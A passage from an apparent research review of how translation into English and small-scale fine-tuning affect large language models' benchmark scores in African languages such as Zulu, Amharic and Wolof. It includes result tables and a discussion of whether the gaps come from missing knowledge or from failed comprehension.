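Translation helped the two open models in nearly every language and closed between a quarter and a third of their gap with English. Across the three *IrokoBench* tasks, Gemma 2 27B rose from 37.1% to 48.0% and Llama 3.1 70B from 34.0% to 46.5%. GPT-4o fell from 59.0% to 49.6% because it already read most of these languages better than NLLB could translate them. On AfriMMLU, translation helped GPT-4o only in Amharic, Ewe (which it could hardly read) and, very slightly, Twi.

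Translation barely changed the open models' scores in Wolof. Adelani and colleagues attribute this to poor translation, which is plausible. If they are right, the Wolof result provides almost no evidence about what the models know.

The French row gives an idea of how much machine translation lowers scores. French has plenty of text, so NLLB should handle it well, yet all three models scored 9 to 13 points lower on French questions that NLLB had translated into English than on the English originals. Some of that loss may come from the human translation into French, but translation would lower Zulu scores by a similar amount even if a model knew the answers.

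Alhanai and colleagues ran a version of the same experiment on reading and medicine when they had the human translations machine-translated back into English.

| % correct, direct → translated into English, 2024 | Llama 3 70B, Belebele | Llama 3 70B, clinical knowledge | GPT-4o, Belebele | GPT-4o, clinical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English original | 94.6 | 82.3 | 95.9 | 89.8 |
| Afrikaans | 84.8 → 89.8 | 71.3 → 81.5 | 94.4 → 92.0 | 87.2 → 87.5 |
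| Zulu | 36.7 → 65.7 | 39.2 → 66.4 | 79.7 → 71.0 | 79.6 → 78.9 |
| Xhosa | 36.8 → 72.7 | 38.5 → 68.7 | 82.8 → 77.0 | 78.5 → 77.7 |
| Amharic | 35.1 → 77.2 | 33.6 → 74.0 | 78.0 → 81.2 | 70.6 → 86.4 |
| Igbo | 35.9 → 53.4 | 33.6 → 54.0 | 71.3 → 62.8 | 63.0 → 58.9 |
| Bambara | 35.6 → 40.0 | 32.5 → 56.2 | 38.3 → 49.1 | 40.0 → 66.4 |
| Mean of the 11 African languages | 41.2 → 67.2 | 40.6 → 65.5 | 76.0 → 73.3 | 70.6 → 73.9 |

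Translation into English raised Llama 3 70B's scores by about 25 points on both tests and more than doubled its Amharic score on clinical knowledge. Phi 3 Mini's Zulu score on Belebele rose from 28.3% to 62.2%. These models clearly had a great deal of knowledge and reading skill that they could not use in Zulu or Amharic. For GPT-4o, translation made little difference on average.

Translating questions into English probably helps more in these tests than it would in a clinic. The African-language text was originally translated from English, so it is easier to translate back than a question a patient has typed. The test answers are also single letters, which need no translation. A Zulu-speaking patient would need the reply in Zulu, and a translation error in either direction could make it wrong.

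### What translation can and cannot separate

When translating questions into English greatly improves a model's score, that is good evidence that the model already had the knowledge. Any remaining gap with English is poor evidence of missing knowledge, because the translation may not preserve what the question was asking. GPT-4o scored 11 points higher than Llama 3.1 70B on the English AfriMMLU, but less than 5 points higher on NLLB's English translation of the Zulu questions. Both models received the same flawed text, and a better model can't recover a condition or a negation that the translator dropped.

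If a Zulu question were translated perfectly into English, a model would be answering the original English question, and its gap with English would disappear whatever the cause. Translation fixes both a failure to understand Zulu and a failure to retrieve knowledge when asked in Zulu, so a gain in score can't show which of the two it fixed.

Comparing Belebele with the medical exam helps a little to separate the two explanations, because reading comprehension requires almost no recall. If models also had much more trouble recalling knowledge in African languages, translation should recover more of the gap on the medical exam than on Belebele. For Llama 3 70B, it recovered about 60% of the gap on clinical knowledge and 49% on Belebele, or 61% and 53% without Bambara. This is only a hint that recall matters, because a long passage gives a translator more chances to get a necessary detail wrong,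 which could produce the same difference.

Grimbly used NLLB to translate AfriMMLU questions for eight newer open models, all smaller than 32 billion parameters. Translation raised their accuracy in the African languages by 9 points on average. This is a modest share of the gap, since the seven models in his main comparison were 34 points less accurate in these languages than in English. Translation also made the models' confidence a slightly better guide to which answers were right, closing about a quarter of the difference with English on questions matched for difficulty in English. Translation errors must account for some of the remaining gap, but the experiment did not allow him to measure how much.

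### What a few hundred questions can teach

Fine-tuning leaves the question in Zulu and changes the model instead. Alhanai and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B by going through the 200 college medicine questions three times. They adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and one graphics processor could handle the training.

When the model was trained and tested in the same language, its clinical knowledge score rose by an average of 17.4 points, from 40.6% to 58.0%. It gained 14.0 points in Zulu, 15.2 in Xhosa and 25.6 in Amharic, but only 9.1 in Bambara. The same training raised its Belebele scores by 9.4 points and its virology scores by 3.5. Training on 640 Winogrande sentences instead raised Belebele scores by 6.4 points but clinical knowledge scores by only 1.2.

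The 200 questions total about 13,000 English words, roughly 40 pages, so they can't have taught the model much new medicine. The English version contains the same facts, and training on it raised the model's English score on clinical knowledge from 82.3% to 84.9% but its Zulu score only from 39.2% to 39.3%. Training on the English questions also teaches the model to reply with a letter, so practice with the format can't explain the Zulu gain either.

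Forty pages are also too few to teach a language. Llama 3 must have learned more Zulu and Amharic in pre-training than its scores near chance suggested, and fine-tuning made that knowledge usable. During fine-tuning, it may also have picked up the Zulu for common medical words such as "patient" or "blood pressure", which recur throughout an exam. The calculation from reading scores gives some support to this explanation. After fine-tuning, the model's average reading score would predict 46% on clinical knowledge, but it scored 58%. Its gain was mostly specific to medicine, and probably came from connecting medical wording in the African language to facts it had learned in English.

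The team also varied the amount and quality of the training questions. They asked GPT-4o to rate from 1 to 10 how much each question would help improve the model's score on the target test. They averaged three ratings per question and compared the highest-rated third of the questions with the lowest-rated third.

| Llama 3 70B, clinical knowledge, mean of 11 languages (%) | Lowest-rated third | Highest-rated third |
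|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.6 | 40.6 |
| 17 questions | 43.9 | 46.2 |
| 33 questions | 43.4 | 48.7 |
| 50 questions | 43.3 | 51.0 |
| 66 questions | 45.1 | 51.5 |

Using better-rated questions raised scores by 5.4 points on average, and doubling the number of questions from 33 to 66 raised them by 2.3. Seventeen well-rated questions helped more than 66 poorly rated ones. In Amharic, 17 well-rated questions raised the score from 33.6% to 48.2%. In Zulu, 17 made almost no difference, but 66 raised the score from 39.2% to 50.2%.

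GPT-4o's "quality" ratings could reflect how well written a question was or how closely it resembled the clinical exam questions. Either way, a team with a small budget could use the result by paying for a few dozen carefully chosen questions close to the ones its users will ask.

Translation helped Llama 3 more than fine-tuning did. On clinical knowledge, the model averaged 65.5% with the question translated first and 58.0% after full fine-tuning, and the difference in Zulu was 13 points. With either method, it did much worse than in English. GPT-4o averaged 70.6% without translation or fine-tuning.

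### Reaching the same facts from different languages

DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, scored 13 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on the HeadQA medical questions in Zulu. The two were level in English, so they probably know about the same amount of medicine. Written reasoning may let a model restate a Zulu question in a language where its knowledge is easier to reach. Better training in Zulu, which DeepSeek may have given R1, would produce the same result.

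HuatuoGPT-o1 used English as an intermediate step in its written reasoning about Thai questions. Adelani and colleagues suspect that models generally reason better in English than in other languages, because translation into English raised the open models' scores most on arithmetic (by 17.6 points for Gemma 2 27B and 21.0 for Llama 3.1 70B).

A model could also turn a question into something close to English internally, without writing any English. Test scores can't show whether it does. Zhou and colleagues got better-calibrated confidence from earlier layers, which is a possible hint that it does. The last layers may partly spoil a judgement the model has already formed when they convert it into the language of the answer. But the answers in those tests were single letters, which leaves little to convert, so this explanation is only a guess.

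Trouble with recall is easier to see in languages that models read well. Bui and colleagues review several studies of this kind in medicine. Schlicht and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers to health questions were substantially inconsistent across English, German, Turkish and Chinese. Xu and Hu (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen3 mental health tasks in Chinese and English. When prompted in Chinese, the models made more stigmatising judgements and underestimated the severity of depression. Neither model has much difficulty understanding Chinese, so the language of the question seems to affect which of its learned associations a model uses. For the same reason, even a model that reads Zulu perfectly could answer a question differently in Zulu than in English.

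A model may be right to answer the same medical question differently in German and English if its German answer follows German guidelines. Questions with the same answer everywhere, such as which vitamin helps blood to clot, are therefore a better test of recall.

For any such question, a developer could use three prompts to distinguish missing knowledge from failure to understand. The prompts would ask the model to answer the question in English, translate the Xhosa version into English, and answer the Xhosa version. If the English answer and the translation are right but the Xhosa answer is wrong, the model understood the question and knew the fact but failed to use it when answering in Xhosa. A wrong translation would suggest that the model did not understand the question well, although a model may understand a question that it translates badly.
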